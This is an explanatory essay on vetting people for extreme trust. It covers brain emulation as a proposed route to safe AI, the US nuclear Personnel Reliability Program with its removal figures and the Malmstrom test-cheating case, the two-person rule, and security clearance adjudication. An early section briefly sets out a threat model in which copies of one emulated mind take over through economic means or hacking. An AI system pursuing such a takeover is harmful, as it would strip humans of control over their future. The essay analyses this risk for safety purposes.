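# Screening and vetting individuals for positions of extreme trust

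## What it means to trust a person with extreme power

Selecting people for positions of trust means deciding, before they hold some power, whether it is safe to leave them alone with it. Armed forces do this for crews who handle nuclear weapons, governments for officials who read state secrets, space agencies for astronauts, and shops for cashiers. Some writers on artificial intelligence have described a position with far more power than any of these, that of a person whose mind is copied into a powerful AI. Could any selection process show beforehand that this was the right person? Much of the difficulty is that "right" can mean skilled, dependable, loyal, or unwilling to abuse power when nobody is watching, and a candidate can have one of these qualities but badly lack another.

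### Copying a person

A brain emulation is a working software copy of a particular person's brain. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, describe three steps towards one. Researchers record the activity of neurons while the brain is alive. After death they fix the brain chemically, slice it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and trace from the images which neurons connect to which. Then they build a computer model, tune it until it reproduces the recorded activity, and join it to a simulated or robotic body. The report calls a model an emulation only if it produces the original's behaviour through the same internal causes; a model that only matches the outputs is a simulation. For example, a language model trained on somebody's diary is a simulation. It can imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood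 memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably invent one, whereas a true emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. This difference is decisive for selection because whatever an examiner learns about a candidate carries over to the copy only if the copy acts for the candidate's own reasons, including in situations that no diary covers.

Nobody is close to emulating a human brain. The start-up Eon Systems has claimed an emulation of a fruit fly's brain, with over 125,000 neurons, in a simulated body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. The brain model that Eon published rests on a 2024 paper by Philip Shiu and colleagues. According to the neuroscientist Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, they gave every neuron the same electrical properties and scaled the strength of all connections by one constant,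 found by trial and error. Mineault writes of a later wave of fly demonstrations that "we have not uploaded flies". A wiring map gives the number of connections between neurons but omits, among other things, how strong and how fast each one is. The differences that make one person more honest than another could well lie in those details. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* puts the first running emulation of a human brain a few decades away, but this is only a guess from trends in scanning and tracing.

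The idea is attractive because people already know something about people. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon says emulations are a relatively known quantity compared with other AI because they have our values. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities.) An AI designed from scratch could have almost any goals, and she expects that most changes to the world as large as it could make would kill us. Copied researchers would at least start from human wants, and could then work at high speed on making other AI safe. *Whole brain emulation*, a page by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists the same advantage but questions it. It is unclear whether a person's motives would survive in a digital environment so alien to the brain, and the motives may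 be bad to begin with, since humans can be untrustworthy, selfish and cruel. The Asimov Press essay's writer also began by hoping to put human values into AI and is now less sure of it. Careful selection could help with the risk of copying a bad person, but could do rather little if a good person's motives change after the copying.

### How much trust a position demands

Positions of trust differ in how much damage the holder can do, who can detect and stop it, and whether anyone can undo it. A cashier can steal the contents of a drawer, perhaps many times, but cameras and a count of the till at the end of the shift can reveal the theft, and the shop can replace the money. An analyst cleared to read government secrets can expose agents and get them killed. Colleagues or access logs may reveal the leak, though sometimes only years later. The government can limit the harm by changing codes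 and moving people to safety, but it cannot take back what a foreign intelligence service has read.

A missile officer could do more damage than almost anyone else in a position of trust, and no one can recall a ballistic missile in flight. But the officer is overseen more like the cashier than the analyst. A launch requires at least two officers acting together on an order from above, so that no country has to rely on one officer's character.

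The copied mind would combine the worst of these. 80,000 Hours classes emulation as a form of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Salamon points out that once digital minds exist, someone could run billions of copies wherever there is hardware, and run them faster than a brain. At a thousandfold speed-up, a four-year lead over a rival would give a copy four thousand years of thinking time, and the copy would live through eleven months while its supervisor slept for eight hours. She also raises the possibility that a clan of copies of one person could take over by economic means or by hacking. This might be hard to undo because, as 80,000 Hours notes, digital people would not age or die, so their values could stay in place for a very long time, in the worst case under a stable totalitarian state.

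The copy starts with one advantage over any employee. While its makers control the hardware, they can save the copy, test it, and restart it from an earlier state as often as they like. They might lose that control. The two-person rule used for missile officers also wouldn't transfer easily, because it depends on two people being unlikely to share a flaw, and two copies of one person have all the same flaws.

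Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". A shop with cameras over every till therefore needs cooperation from its cashiers but only a little trust. Mayer and colleagues add that strong controls make good conduct weaker evidence of trustworthiness, since observers may attribute it to the controls. This makes it harder to choose people for great power. The officer's clean record partly reflects how well the two-person rule works. Any candidate for copying would have a similar record, built up among colleagues, police and courts, and the post in question might have none of these.

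### Competence, reliability, loyalty and trustworthiness

Mayer and colleagues attribute trustworthiness to ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is the set of skills that lets a person have influence within a specific domain, so a firm may trust an engineer to do the analysis but not to deal with an important customer. Benevolence is the extent to which a person wants to do good to the truster, aside from any profit motive, like a mentor who helps a junior colleague for no reward. Integrity means adhering to principles that the truster finds acceptable. The principles must be acceptable because someone who pursues profit at all costs is also following a principle.

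Mayer and colleagues use "ability" for what most people call competence. Loyalty falls under benevolence, but it is an attachment to someone in particular, so a person can be devoted to an employer and indifferent to everyone else. Reliability means doing an assigned duty correctly, soberly and as ordered, every time. Mayer and colleagues use "trustworthiness" for ability, benevolence and integrity together, and treat it as a matter of degree. For positions of extreme power, it is more useful to define trustworthiness narrowly, as not abusing entrusted power even when the abuse would benefit the person and go unseen. Of the three qualities, integrity is the closest to this definition.

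Decent evidence suggests that people weigh the three factors separately. In *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Trust Propensity*, Colquitt, Scott and LePine pooled 132 samples of adults in work settings. Ability correlated with trust at 0.67, benevolence at 0.63 and integrity at 0.62, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one. After accounting for the overlap among the factors, their weights were 0.39, 0.26 and 0.15. Colquitt and colleagues explain the separate effects by distinguishing ability, which covers what a person can do, from character, which covers what a person will do. But these numbers measure whom people trust, based on their impressions of their bosses and colleagues. Nobody checked whether those bosses and colleagues would have abused power given the chance. If anything, the weights are a reason for caution, because ability counted for most and offers no protection against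 a capable person with bad aims.

A person can have some of these qualities and lack others, as two imaginary officers show. The first has not been late, drunk or wrong about a checklist in fifteen years, but he would carry out a criminal order because it was an order. He is competent, reliable and loyal to his superiors. Whether he has integrity, on Mayer and colleagues' definition, depends on who is judging him, because the commander who gave the order finds his principles acceptable and the people in the target city do not. He is also predictable, but Mayer and colleagues think predictability is not enough for trust. They give the example of a superior who always "shoots the messenger", whose staff don't bring him bad news because they know how he will react. The officer would never abuse power on his own account, but he would let someone else abuse it through him. Copying him into an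 AI would hand the power to whoever gave the AI its orders, so the selectors would have needed to examine that person instead.

The second officer leaves safes unlocked and misreads checklists, but neither money nor threats would get her to betray anyone. A foreign agent can profit as much from the unlocked safe as from treason. The three-factor model describes her poorly because the coding scheme that Colquitt and colleagues used treats reliability as a synonym for integrity, grouping it with fairness and promise-keeping. A questionnaire built on that scheme would lower her integrity score for the unlocked safe and raise it for her principles. It might do the reverse for the first officer and give both of them the same middling score.

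The safer choice between them depends on the post. A launch crew is probably safer with the first, provided that the orders are lawful, because the institution supplies the judgement and needs someone to carry it out exactly. An institution can also do a good deal about carelessness, with second signatures and alarms on the safe, but much less about someone who does wrong deliberately and knows where the alarms are. A mind with nobody above it must supply its own judgement, and the first officer's fifteen good years are very little evidence of how well she would do that. Her carelessness would also matter a good deal in that position, since every copy would have it. Mayer and colleagues insist that the question "Do you trust them?" is incomplete until someone adds what the trust is for, and no human has yet held the post of a copied mind.

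### The vocabulary of selection

Screening means comparing candidates with a fixed standard before they enter a role, as when an air force rejects every applicant whose eyesight falls below a limit. Vetting means investigating one person's history and circumstances to decide whether to trust them with a role, for example by asking a former landlord about unpaid rent. Selectors can "select out" by rejecting candidates with a disqualifying trait, such as a drinking problem in a pilot. They can also "select in" by choosing the candidates with the most of a desired trait, such as the ten calmest of fifty applicants for a polar station. Selecting out leaves a pool of candidates with nothing known against them, but it doesn't rank them.

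The criterion is the recorded later conduct that a test is meant to predict. For a test of cashiers' honesty, it might be dismissal for theft, which leaves out thieves who were never caught. The validity coefficient is the correlation between test score and criterion, from 0 to 1. If a shop later dismisses high and low scorers for theft at the same rate, the validity is 0. The base rate is the share of a population that will engage in the conduct. If 20 of 1,000 cashiers will steal, the base rate is 2 percent.

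Vetting produces a false positive when it flags a trustworthy person as a risk, such as an honest applicant who gives some odd answers, and a false negative when it passes an untrustworthy one, such as a thief who is then given the key to the safe. How much harm each error does depends on the post. A shop that turns away too many honest applicants runs out of staff. Someone choosing a single mind to copy could turn away thousands of good people with little harm to the project, but might not survive one false negative.

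Suppose a test has a validity of 0.3. Statisticians often square a correlation to get the share of variation that one measure explains in another, which here is 9 percent. Randolph and Edmondson (2005), in *Using the Binomial Effect Size Display (BESD)*, warn that squaring can make an effect of practical importance look negligible. They recommend a display that Rosenthal (1982) introduced with Donald Rubin in *A Simple, General Purpose Display of Magnitude of Experimental Effect*. It shows two groups of 100 people, one doing well at a rate of 0.50 + *r*/2 and the other at 0.50 − *r*/2, so with a correlation of 0.3, 65 people do well in the first group and 35 in the second.

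That formula treats test scores as either high or low and conduct as either good or bad, but both mostly come in degrees. If the 0.3 correlation is between two graded measures that jointly follow a bell curve, and each is then split at its median, the rate of good conduct among high scorers is 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π, or just under 60 percent.

| Group of 100 people | In the better half for conduct, if the 0.3 relates two yes-or-no measures | In the better half for conduct, if the 0.3 relates two graded measures |
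|---|---|---|
| Above the median test score | 65 | 60 |
| Below the median test score | 35 | 40 |

A worthless test would put 50 in every cell. An effect of this size is respectable by the standards of medicine and psychology. The examples that Randolph and Edmondson reproduce include psychotherapy, with a correlation of 0.32, and the early AIDS drug AZT, with 0.23. An employer who hires all 100 people from the upper group gains from the test, and can dismiss some of the 35 or 40 who disappoint. Someone who copies one person from that group depends entirely on that person, whose odds of doing well are roughly three to two.

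Critics of the display, whose objections Randolph and Edmondson also report, call it a misleading "what if" because it imposes an even split on data that may not have been close to evenly split. The objection is serious here. Half of any group falls below the median for conduct by definition, but far fewer than half of cashiers steal, and a far smaller share of analysts sell secrets. When misconduct is that rare, most of the people flagged by a test of this validity will be innocent.

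## Certifying people as reliable for nuclear weapons work

In 1958 an American sergeant who maintained nuclear weapons at Sculthorpe, an airbase in eastern England, threatened to kill himself by firing a pistol at a nuclear bomb. His supervisors talked him out of it. Officials confirmed the case only four years later, according to Realtime1960s' *Defense Department Orders Precautions*, dated 28 November 1962. By then the Pentagon was ordering every service to screen the people who might control or handle nuclear weapons. The Air Force started its own screening scheme the same year.

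Those orders grew into the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP), under which commanders still decide who may work with the country's nuclear weapons. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Assurance* (2016) renamed the policy behind it. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024) uses "Personnel Reliability Assurance Program" as the umbrella term for the PRP and a parallel scheme for the armed security forces. The two schemes differ more in administration than in substance.

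### One officer's path through the program

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015, last amended in 2022) divides the posts that require certification into two levels, "critical" and the lower "controlled". A Minuteman launch officer's post is critical because a missile crew can cause a launch. Posts that combine access to a weapon with enough technical knowledge to tamper with it unnoticed are also critical. A crane operator who lifts warheads has access but lacks that knowledge, so the post is controlled, as is an armed guard's, while a cook on the same base needs no certification.

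The candidate needs a background investigation that closed within the past five years and a favourable adjudication, the official decision, based on the investigation's evidence, that the candidate is eligible for Top Secret information. The Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) uses the result of the clearance process, which has its own procedures, including automated record checks. A clinician then reviews the candidate's health records and has to evaluate the candidate personally only if the records are inadequate. That evaluation includes a mental health consultation only if something indicates a need for one. The candidate also takes drug tests.

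The candidate is next reviewed by the certifying official, who is normally the unit's commander, according to *AF improves its personnel reliability program* (Colón-Francia and Fortner, 2014). He goes through her personnel file and interviews her. He spends much of the interview explaining why the work matters, what the standards are, and what she will have to report about herself and her colleagues.

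The certifying official decides whether a candidate is dependable, alert, technically able and emotionally stable, with sound judgement, personal integrity, allegiance to the United States and "a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty". A few facts exclude a candidate automatically, such as selling illegal drugs or ever having used a drug that could cause flashbacks. The official weighs nearly everything else. Debts from a medical emergency count for less than debts from gambling, and an old, isolated offence counts for less than a recent pattern. The Department of Defense manual calls for "an overall common sense judgment" and sets no score or pass mark. The official's loss of confidence in a candidate is also an automatic exclusion, so the official can reject someone over a doubt that he cannot prove.

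People certified for nuclear weapons work undergo continuing evaluation, with repeated checks on their conduct on and off duty for as long as they hold the post. The Air Force tests its certified military members for drugs every calendar year. Certified people must report medical treatment that might affect their reliability, even a video consultation with a civilian doctor, and they must report colleagues whose behaviour worries them. Under the Department of the Air Force rules, failing to do so may cast doubt on their own reliability. If they go on leave or deployment for more than 60 days with nobody able to observe them, staff check their records for that period and the commander interviews them again.

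Suppose she reports that she has been drinking heavily after a divorce, and a doctor diagnoses alcohol use disorder. The commander must at least suspend her, for up to three months at first and up to a year in all. If he concludes that she no longer meets the standards, he decertifies her, gives her the reasons in writing within 15 working days, and sends the case to a more senior reviewing official. She can return only after treatment, a year of strict aftercare and a favourable medical opinion. The Department of the Air Force insists that removal is not a punishment and need not count against her in other work. She may see it differently, since she lost the job she trained for after reporting her drinking, while a colleague who drinks as much but doesn't report it is still in his job.

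The Department of Energy, whose laboratories and plants build and maintain the warheads, has a scheme that ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025) describes as closely related to the PRP. The department's *Human Reliability Program* (2004), a regulation known as 10 CFR Part 712, merged an older security programme with one for the safety of hands-on work on nuclear explosives. The department's *Human Reliability Program* (2018) amended the regulation. Workers must requalify every year through reviews by supervisors, doctors, managers and security staff. They also take random alcohol tests, have a yearly interview with a psychologist, and sit a standard psychological test on entry and every three years after that.

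A civilian who assembles a warhead gets a psychological examination, but the lieutenant who could launch it may never have one. *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1991) listed standardised psychological testing among the improvements that the military had not adopted. The Pentagon and the Energy Department also have different rules on hallucinogens. The Pentagon excludes anyone who has ever used a drug that could cause flashbacks, while the Energy Department asks for five years without hallucinogens and no flashbacks since. Because both rules cover work on the same weapons, the departments would probably have settled on a single rule if either had good data on when the risk ends.

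### What the removal figures mean

In Abrams (1986), in *Sources of Human Instability in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, the number of people with access to American nuclear weapons is about 120,000, and commanders had recently removed 1,400 in a single year for drug and alcohol abuse alone. His 1991 paper extended the count to 1990, using the Pentagon's annual reports. These are some of the years from Abrams:

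| Year | People in the program | Decertified that year | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
| 1978 | 116,253 | 5,797 | 5.0% |
| 1983 | 104,772 | 5,085 | 4.9% |
| 1984 | 103,832 | 3,766 | 3.6% |
| 1986 | 97,693 | 2,531 | 2.6% |
| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

Over the sixteen years, commanders decertified about 66,000 people. Drug abuse accounted for 30 percent of these cases; mental, physical or character traits for 20 percent; courts martial and similar misconduct for 16 percent; poor attitude for 15 percent; alcohol for 11 percent; and negligence for 8 percent.

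Newer public figures are mostly head counts. *Defense Nuclear Enterprise*, by the congressional auditor GAO, tabulates the certified military personnel of each service at the end of 2016. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Personnel Reliability Program Reworked* cites an internal assessment that put the Air Force's number at 12,000 in 2012. The services still report decertifications to the Pentagon every year, by cause, but the Department of Defense manual does not provide for publishing them. The form it recommends has lines for people certified, pending, decertified and reinstated, but not for candidates whom commanders turned down at the start. Even the full reports would therefore not show how selective the programme is.

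A removal rate is hard to interpret because it is the product of two unknowns, the share of certified people who are unreliable and the share of those people whom commanders catch. A 3 percent rate could mean that 3 percent are unreliable and commanders find all of them, or that 30 percent are unreliable and commanders find a tenth of them. Selection and detection both work very well in the first case and very poorly in the second. A high rate is also ambiguous, since it could result from vigilant commanders or careless recruiting.

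People interpreted the removal figures to suit their own views. When the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1985) reported roughly 5,000 removals a year, Abrams took them as a sign that thousands of people with similar problems were still on duty, while a Pentagon spokesman said that the military was satisfied with its programme. In 1991 Abrams inferred from the latest figures that at least 1,900 unstable people were in the nuclear forces at any one time. The figures didn't support that inference, because the 1,900 were people whom commanders had already found and removed, some of them for negligence or a bad attitude, and nobody knew how many unstable people remained.

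Surveys measured drug use in the military independently of removals from nuclear work. In a 1980 Pentagon survey of over 15,000 randomly chosen service members, 27 percent said they had used drugs in the past 30 days. That year, commanders removed 4.7 percent of nuclear personnel for all causes combined. If only 9 percent of nuclear personnel used drugs, a third of the rate in the survey, commanders would have caught only about half of the users even if every removal had been for drugs. An army case that Abrams describes is consistent with this estimate. A husband and wife who sold marijuana in a nuclear missile battalion said that 125 others in the unit were users. Of these, 23 belonged to the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) and kept their places for lack of hard evidence.

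Abrams thinks the rate fell after 1983 mainly because of urine testing and the "zero tolerance" policy that the military introduced in 1981, though laxer monitoring or better initial screening could also explain the fall. Surveys support his view. Among service members aged 18 to 25, reported drug use in the past month dropped from nearly 40 percent in 1980 to about 14 percent in 1985. If he is right, the programme's biggest measurable improvement came from changing how people behaved once they were in rather than from choosing better people.

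### The missing comparison

Testing whether certification predicts anything would require comparing the later conduct of people who passed with that of people who failed, but no such study of the PRP seems to have been published. People who fail are not allowed to work with nuclear weapons, so researchers cannot observe how they would have behaved in those jobs. This is an extreme form of range restriction, in which a measured correlation is weakened because only people who passed the selection can be observed. The services could still run a partial test fairly easily, because rejected candidates usually stay in the armed forces. They could check whether these people go on to have more arrests, drink-driving offences and psychiatric discharges than certified people in similar jobs.

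The existing research casts doubt on judgements made at entry. Abrams quotes a 1963 paper reporting that the most dangerous situations in the US Navy had involved men who showed no sign of psychiatric disturbance when first assigned to sensitive duties. He also cites a comparison in which submariners had twice the rate of neuropsychiatric illness of surface sailors between 1968 and 1973. Both groups had gone through the same health screening, so the likely reason is the months of confinement, or else something about the men who volunteer for them. Certification describes a person under the conditions of the examination, and the job itself may change that person.

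Abrams recounts four cases of violence in 1989 and 1990 involving men from the Bangor submarine base in Washington State, where 1,024 people were certified. An 18-year-old Marine shot himself in a guard tower. A technician who helped to fire one submarine's missiles suffocated an elderly couple. A technician from another submarine shot two crewmates and a pawnshop clerk before killing himself, though a lawyer for his family disputed this account. A former commander of a submarine group at the base stabbed two people to death. All four men had held PRP certification, and recent reviews had found no problem with any of them.

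None of these acts involved a nuclear weapon, and murder is so rare that no screening method could be expected to find every murderer. The failures of reporting are more damaging to the programme, because continuing evaluation depends on friends and colleagues for information. The young Marine had talked about suicide, pierced his arms with a needle and claimed to be the reincarnation of a soldier killed in Vietnam. People around the second technician knew that he drank heavily, carried an unregistered gun and claimed to be a trained assassin. Friends and colleagues reported none of this to the two men's superiors.

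### Malmstrom and the guards

In January 2014 the Air Force announced that launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been cheating on their monthly proficiency tests by texting each other answers. By the end of the month it had implicated 92 of the roughly 190 launch officers there, some for cheating and others for knowing about it. Investigators found the messages while looking into drug possession among officers at several bases. In March the Air Force removed nine commanders, and the head of the base's missile wing resigned.

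Commanders treated anything less than a perfect score as a mark against an officer's career, and helping a friend get a perfect score came to seem normal. Lack of knowledge probably did not cause the cheating, since most launch officers passed when the Air Force retested them. All 92 officers were certified as reliable and had a duty to report colleagues. The cheating was a failure of trustworthiness as well as reliability, since it brought a small benefit and went undetected for a long time, and about half of the wing's launch officers took part or kept quiet. The abuse was small, and it would be unfair to infer that these officers would have misused a missile. But it shows that dishonesty can be widespread among people selected for reliability when the incentives favour it.

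The Associated Press reported in 2018 that the Air Force had disciplined 14 airmen over a drug ring in the security forces that guard the missiles at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming, and that courts martial had convicted six of them of using or distributing LSD. Prosecutors did not accuse them of taking it on duty. LSD can cause flashbacks, and a single use is enough to bar someone from the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) under the Pentagon's manual. But the military had dropped LSD from routine urine tests in 2006 because so few people tested positive. Investigators found the ring after an airman posted a video of himself smoking marijuana.

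Commanders also have reasons to overlook problems. Abrams describes a company commander at an army nuclear missile site who for three months ignored a subordinate's request for a drug detection programme, because he knew how hard it would be to replace certified soldiers. But bases face the opposite pressure, to add requirements. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Healthy Crew* quotes an Air Force general who called the PRP "overly bureaucratic" and blamed the wish to pass inspections. In February 2014, weeks after the Malmstrom announcement, the Air Force rewrote its manual to remove requirements that individual bases had added.

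### Why nobody works alone

Under the two-person rule, no individual, however well screened, may be alone with a nuclear weapon or the means of launching one. Each member of the pair must be able to recognise a wrong action by the other. Abrams describes a procedure for launching land-based missiles in which, even after an authorisation code arrives, four officers in two underground capsules must each decide to launch, and the crew of any other capsule in the squadron can send a command to stop the launch.

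The people who designed these rules evidently did not think certification made a person safe enough to work alone. The Department of Defense manual similarly restricts people with interim certification, whom a commander may put to work before their background investigation is finished. They may serve in a pair, but not with another person who has only interim certification.

Requiring a second person greatly reduces the risk of an unauthorised act if the two people's failures are independent, but less so if they are correlated. If each officer has a one in a thousand chance of being willing to take part, and the two are independent, the chance that both are willing is one in a million. In general, if two people each have probability *p* of failing and their failures have correlation *ρ*, the chance that both fail is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). A correlation of only 0.1 raises the chance that both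 officers are willing to about one in ten thousand, and a correlation of 1 raises it to one in a thousand, the same as for a single officer.

The misconduct at Malmstrom shows the danger of that correlation. The officers involved had gone through the same selection, lived on the same base and answered to the same commanders. The two-person rule works best against the lone sergeant with a pistol and less well against a shared grievance or habit. Screening makes this slightly worse if it fills a unit with people of one type.

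### The person who gives the order

The Pentagon's manual does not cover the president, who can order nuclear use without anyone else's consent. The presidency fits the manual's definition of a critical post, which includes anyone who can "directly or indirectly cause the launch or use of a nuclear weapon", but the manual applies only to the Department of Defense and does not list the president among its positions. Unlike the staff who would authenticate and transmit the order, the president does not have to account for debts, drinking or prescriptions.

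In 1973 Major Harold Hering, an Air Force officer with about twenty years of service, was training in California to launch missiles. He asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and told him, in effect, that a launch officer had no need to know. Hering replied that he did need to know, because he was a human being. In 1975 a board of inquiry recommended his discharge for failing to show acceptable qualities of leadership.

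The Air Force had a case for removing Hering, because deterrence depends on a potential attacker believing that crews will respond within minutes. A crew that stops to consider the president's state of mind is not reliable in the sense the job requires. The codes prove where an order came from, and the system leaves the president to judge whether it is wise. But Hering lost his post for asking the question that a trustworthy person would ask before helping to kill millions of people. A selection process that prizes obedience will tend to lose people like him and keep officers who would carry out a criminal order.

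Enrolling the president in the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) would be difficult because someone would have to certify the president. In the PRP, a reviewing official screens and certifies the certifying official, but the reviewing official need not be in the program, so the chain can start with a person nobody has certified. This is tolerable for most posts because the person at the top answers to someone else. A doctor or general with the power to decertify a president could overturn an election and would, in a sense, control the arsenal, so someone would then have to vet the doctor or general. The United States relies on elections, impeachment and the Twenty-fifth Amendment, which lets the vice president and a majority of the cabinet declare a president unable to serve, but all three are slow compared with a missile attack.

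### How much credit screening deserves

Defenders of the programme point out that no one is known to have used an American nuclear weapon without authority. This is an impressive record, given that hundreds of thousands of people have worked with the weapons since 1945. But it's unclear how much of it is due to screening, even leaving aside what a run without failures can prove statistically.

The United States had nuclear weapons for seventeen years before it started a formal reliability programme in 1962, and nobody used one without authority in that time either. Abrams reported in 1991 that Britain screened its nuclear personnel only with the ordinary tests of fitness for military service, and that its weapons had no electronic locks. Britain also has no known case of unauthorised use. These comparisons are weak because Britain's arsenal and the early American one were both far smaller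 than the later American one, but they suggest that unauthorised use is very rare even without special screening.

Engineering also deserves some of the credit. According to an account summarised by the National Security Archive, engineers at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, developed sensing devices that complete the final electrical steps of arming a weapon. In a missile, the devices would do this only during launch, so a handler was less likely to arm one by mistake. The engineers called them "goofproofers", and Air Force officers objected that they had no "goof off" personnel. Such devices, like locks, codes and the rule of two, do not depend on every handler being reliable.

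The case that screening prevents accidents caused by everyday impairment is stronger than the case that it prevents deliberate misuse. Many of the 66,000 people whom commanders removed between 1975 and 1990 would otherwise have gone on working near nuclear weapons while drunk, high or seriously ill, which would very likely have caused more accidents. Abrams considers disorders that make people less efficient and reliable far more significant than one person running amok at the controls. The signs of everyday impairment are frequent and often visible, so a commander who misses them at first may notice them later. Deliberate misuse might give no sign until the day it happened, and the programme has produced no evidence that its certification predicts it.

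## Judging loyalty and risk for a security clearance

Commanders who certify people for nuclear work mostly end up removing those who are drunk, ill or careless. A security clearance addresses a rarer danger, that someone will deliberately give away secrets. To grant one, American officials must find that the applicant is "an acceptable security risk", not that the applicant would never betray their trust. This judgment depends on the applicant's circumstances as well as character.

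The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, sets the standard. Its *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines*, also called Security Executive Agent Directive 4, took effect in June 2017 and bind every executive agency. They cover civil servants, soldiers, contractors and consultants. Like the vetting for nuclear weapons, they exempt the people at the top, in this case the president, the vice president, members of Congress, Supreme Court justices and federal judges appointed by the president.

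### From questionnaire to decision

The applicant starts with a long questionnaire, traditionally Standard Form 86, about homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests. Investigators compare the answers with police, court and credit records. They interview the applicant and, for a Top Secret clearance, people who know him.

The best witnesses are the people closest to the applicant, because most people hide illegal or embarrassing conduct from everyone else. The *Adjudicative Desk Reference* (2014), a handbook from the Defense Department's Personnel Security Research Center (PERSEREC), advises that one well-placed witness who credibly reports misconduct may outweigh many acquaintances who noticed nothing. An opinion is weak evidence without an example, so a neighbour who calls the applicant irresponsible should be able to describe something he did, such as moving out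 of a rented flat without notice.

An official called an adjudicator then judges the file against 13 guidelines. They cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, preference for a foreign country, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, the handling of protected information, outside activities and the use of computers. Each guideline explains a concern, then lists facts that could disqualify an applicant and mitigating conditions that could excuse those facts. For example, drink-driving counts less against an applicant who has since finished treatment and stayed sober.

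The adjudicator must weigh the good and the bad together, under what the directive calls the whole-person concept. She asks how serious the conduct was, how long ago it happened, how old the applicant was, why he did it, whether he is likely to repeat it, and whether anyone could use it to pressure him. There is no score or pass mark. PERSEREC considers human behaviour too complex for fixed thresholds, and names three strengths that can outweigh bad facts: social responsibility, self-control and the ability to keep commitments over time. An applicant with all three may be a good risk despite heavy debts or a drinking problem.

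The directive also requires adjudicators to resolve any doubt in favour of national security. This limits the whole-person concept considerably, because an applicant's good qualities must remove the doubt, not just balance it. The government is choosing to turn away some trustworthy people in the hope of admitting fewer spies.

A 1995 executive order entitles an applicant who is refused a clearance to a written explanation, a chance to reply, and an appeal to a panel. The Department of Defense's *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Review Program* (1992) gives employees of contractors a fuller procedure, including a hearing before an administrative judge if they ask for one. But the courts will not normally reconsider whether an applicant is a good risk, because the Supreme Court left that judgment to the executive branch in 1988. A wrongly refused applicant can therefore correct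 a mistaken credit report fairly easily, but will find it much harder to dispute a prediction about their own behaviour.

### An engineer with debts and a foreign wife

Imagine an engineer at a defence contractor who needs a Top Secret clearance to work on submarine sonar. He owes $42,000, about half of it for his daughter's operation and the rest on credit cards. He stopped paying two of the cards after he was out of work for five months, and he didn't file last year's tax return because he couldn't pay the tax. His wife is a Chinese citizen who has lived in the United States for eleven years. She phones her parents in Chengdu every week, and her brother works for a state-owned telecoms company there. The engineer listed all his in-laws on the questionnaire but left out one of the credit cards.

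Under the financial guideline, the unpaid debts and the missing tax return both count against him. Someone short of money has a motive to sell secrets, and someone who runs up debts may also have poor self-control or little respect for rules. The operation and the unemployment ease the second concern, because the directive excuses debts that were largely beyond a person's control if he acted responsibly once he had them. A repayment plan, credit counselling and an arrangement with the tax authority would also help. None of this removes the motive to sell secrets, because he needs the $42,000 just as badly whatever caused the debt.

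His marriage raises a concern about foreign influence. The directive treats a shared home or contact with foreign relatives as a possible disqualification if it creates a heightened risk of pressure or manipulation, and the adjudicator must consider whether the country is known to target Americans for secrets, as China is. The engineer could argue that his ties to the United States are so deep that he would settle any conflict in its favour, citing his house, his children's school and his career. The adjudicator can't test this directly, so she has to imagine an intelligence officer threatening the brother-in-law's job or freedom and guess what the engineer would do.

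He has done nothing wrong in marrying her. A man of complete integrity can therefore be refused a clearance because of what somebody might do to his relatives, while a single man with worse principles and no family abroad could pass more easily. Acceptable risk differs from trustworthiness here, much as reliability did in the missile crews.

The credit card he omitted may decide the case. If he forgot to list it and told the investigator before she brought it up, the directive allows the adjudicator to excuse the omission. If he admitted it only when she showed him the credit report, that excuse does not apply. Deliberate falsification is one of the few things in the guidelines that closely resemble the later offence, since he would have deceived the government about a security matter for his own benefit.

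The adjudicator could grant the clearance, grant it with a warning, grant it on condition that he submits regular financial statements, or refuse it. The conditional grant seems reasonable if he forgot the card, and a refusal seems likely if he lied. But even if he forgot it, two competent adjudicators could disagree and would probably never find out who was right. One might see a family that got through a bad year, while the other might see a debtor whom a foreign service can reach through his wife.

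### The evidence behind the guidelines

ODNI commissioned a review of whether the then-current 2005 version of the guidelines had any scientific support. Consultants wrote most of the review's papers in 2009 and 2010, and ODNI released the documents in 2016. ClearanceJobs' *New Security Clearance Criteria Released* (2017) describes eight years of study and consultation between the start of this work and the present directive.

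ODNI (2009), on allegiance and foreign ties, and ODNI (2010), on finances, divide the research into three levels. Level 1 evidence links the facts in a clearance file to actual security offences, for example by comparing the past debts of spies and non-spies. Level 2 evidence links those facts to similar misconduct elsewhere. An example would be a finding that corrupt police officers had larger debts than honest ones. Level 3 evidence, the least direct, links an underlying trait, such as poor self-control, to misconduct such as stealing from an employer.

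The reviewers found very little at Level 1. No one had scored the issues in applicants' files, followed the applicants, and correlated the scores with how they later handled secrets. No such study seems to have appeared publicly since. The guidelines therefore have no validity coefficient.

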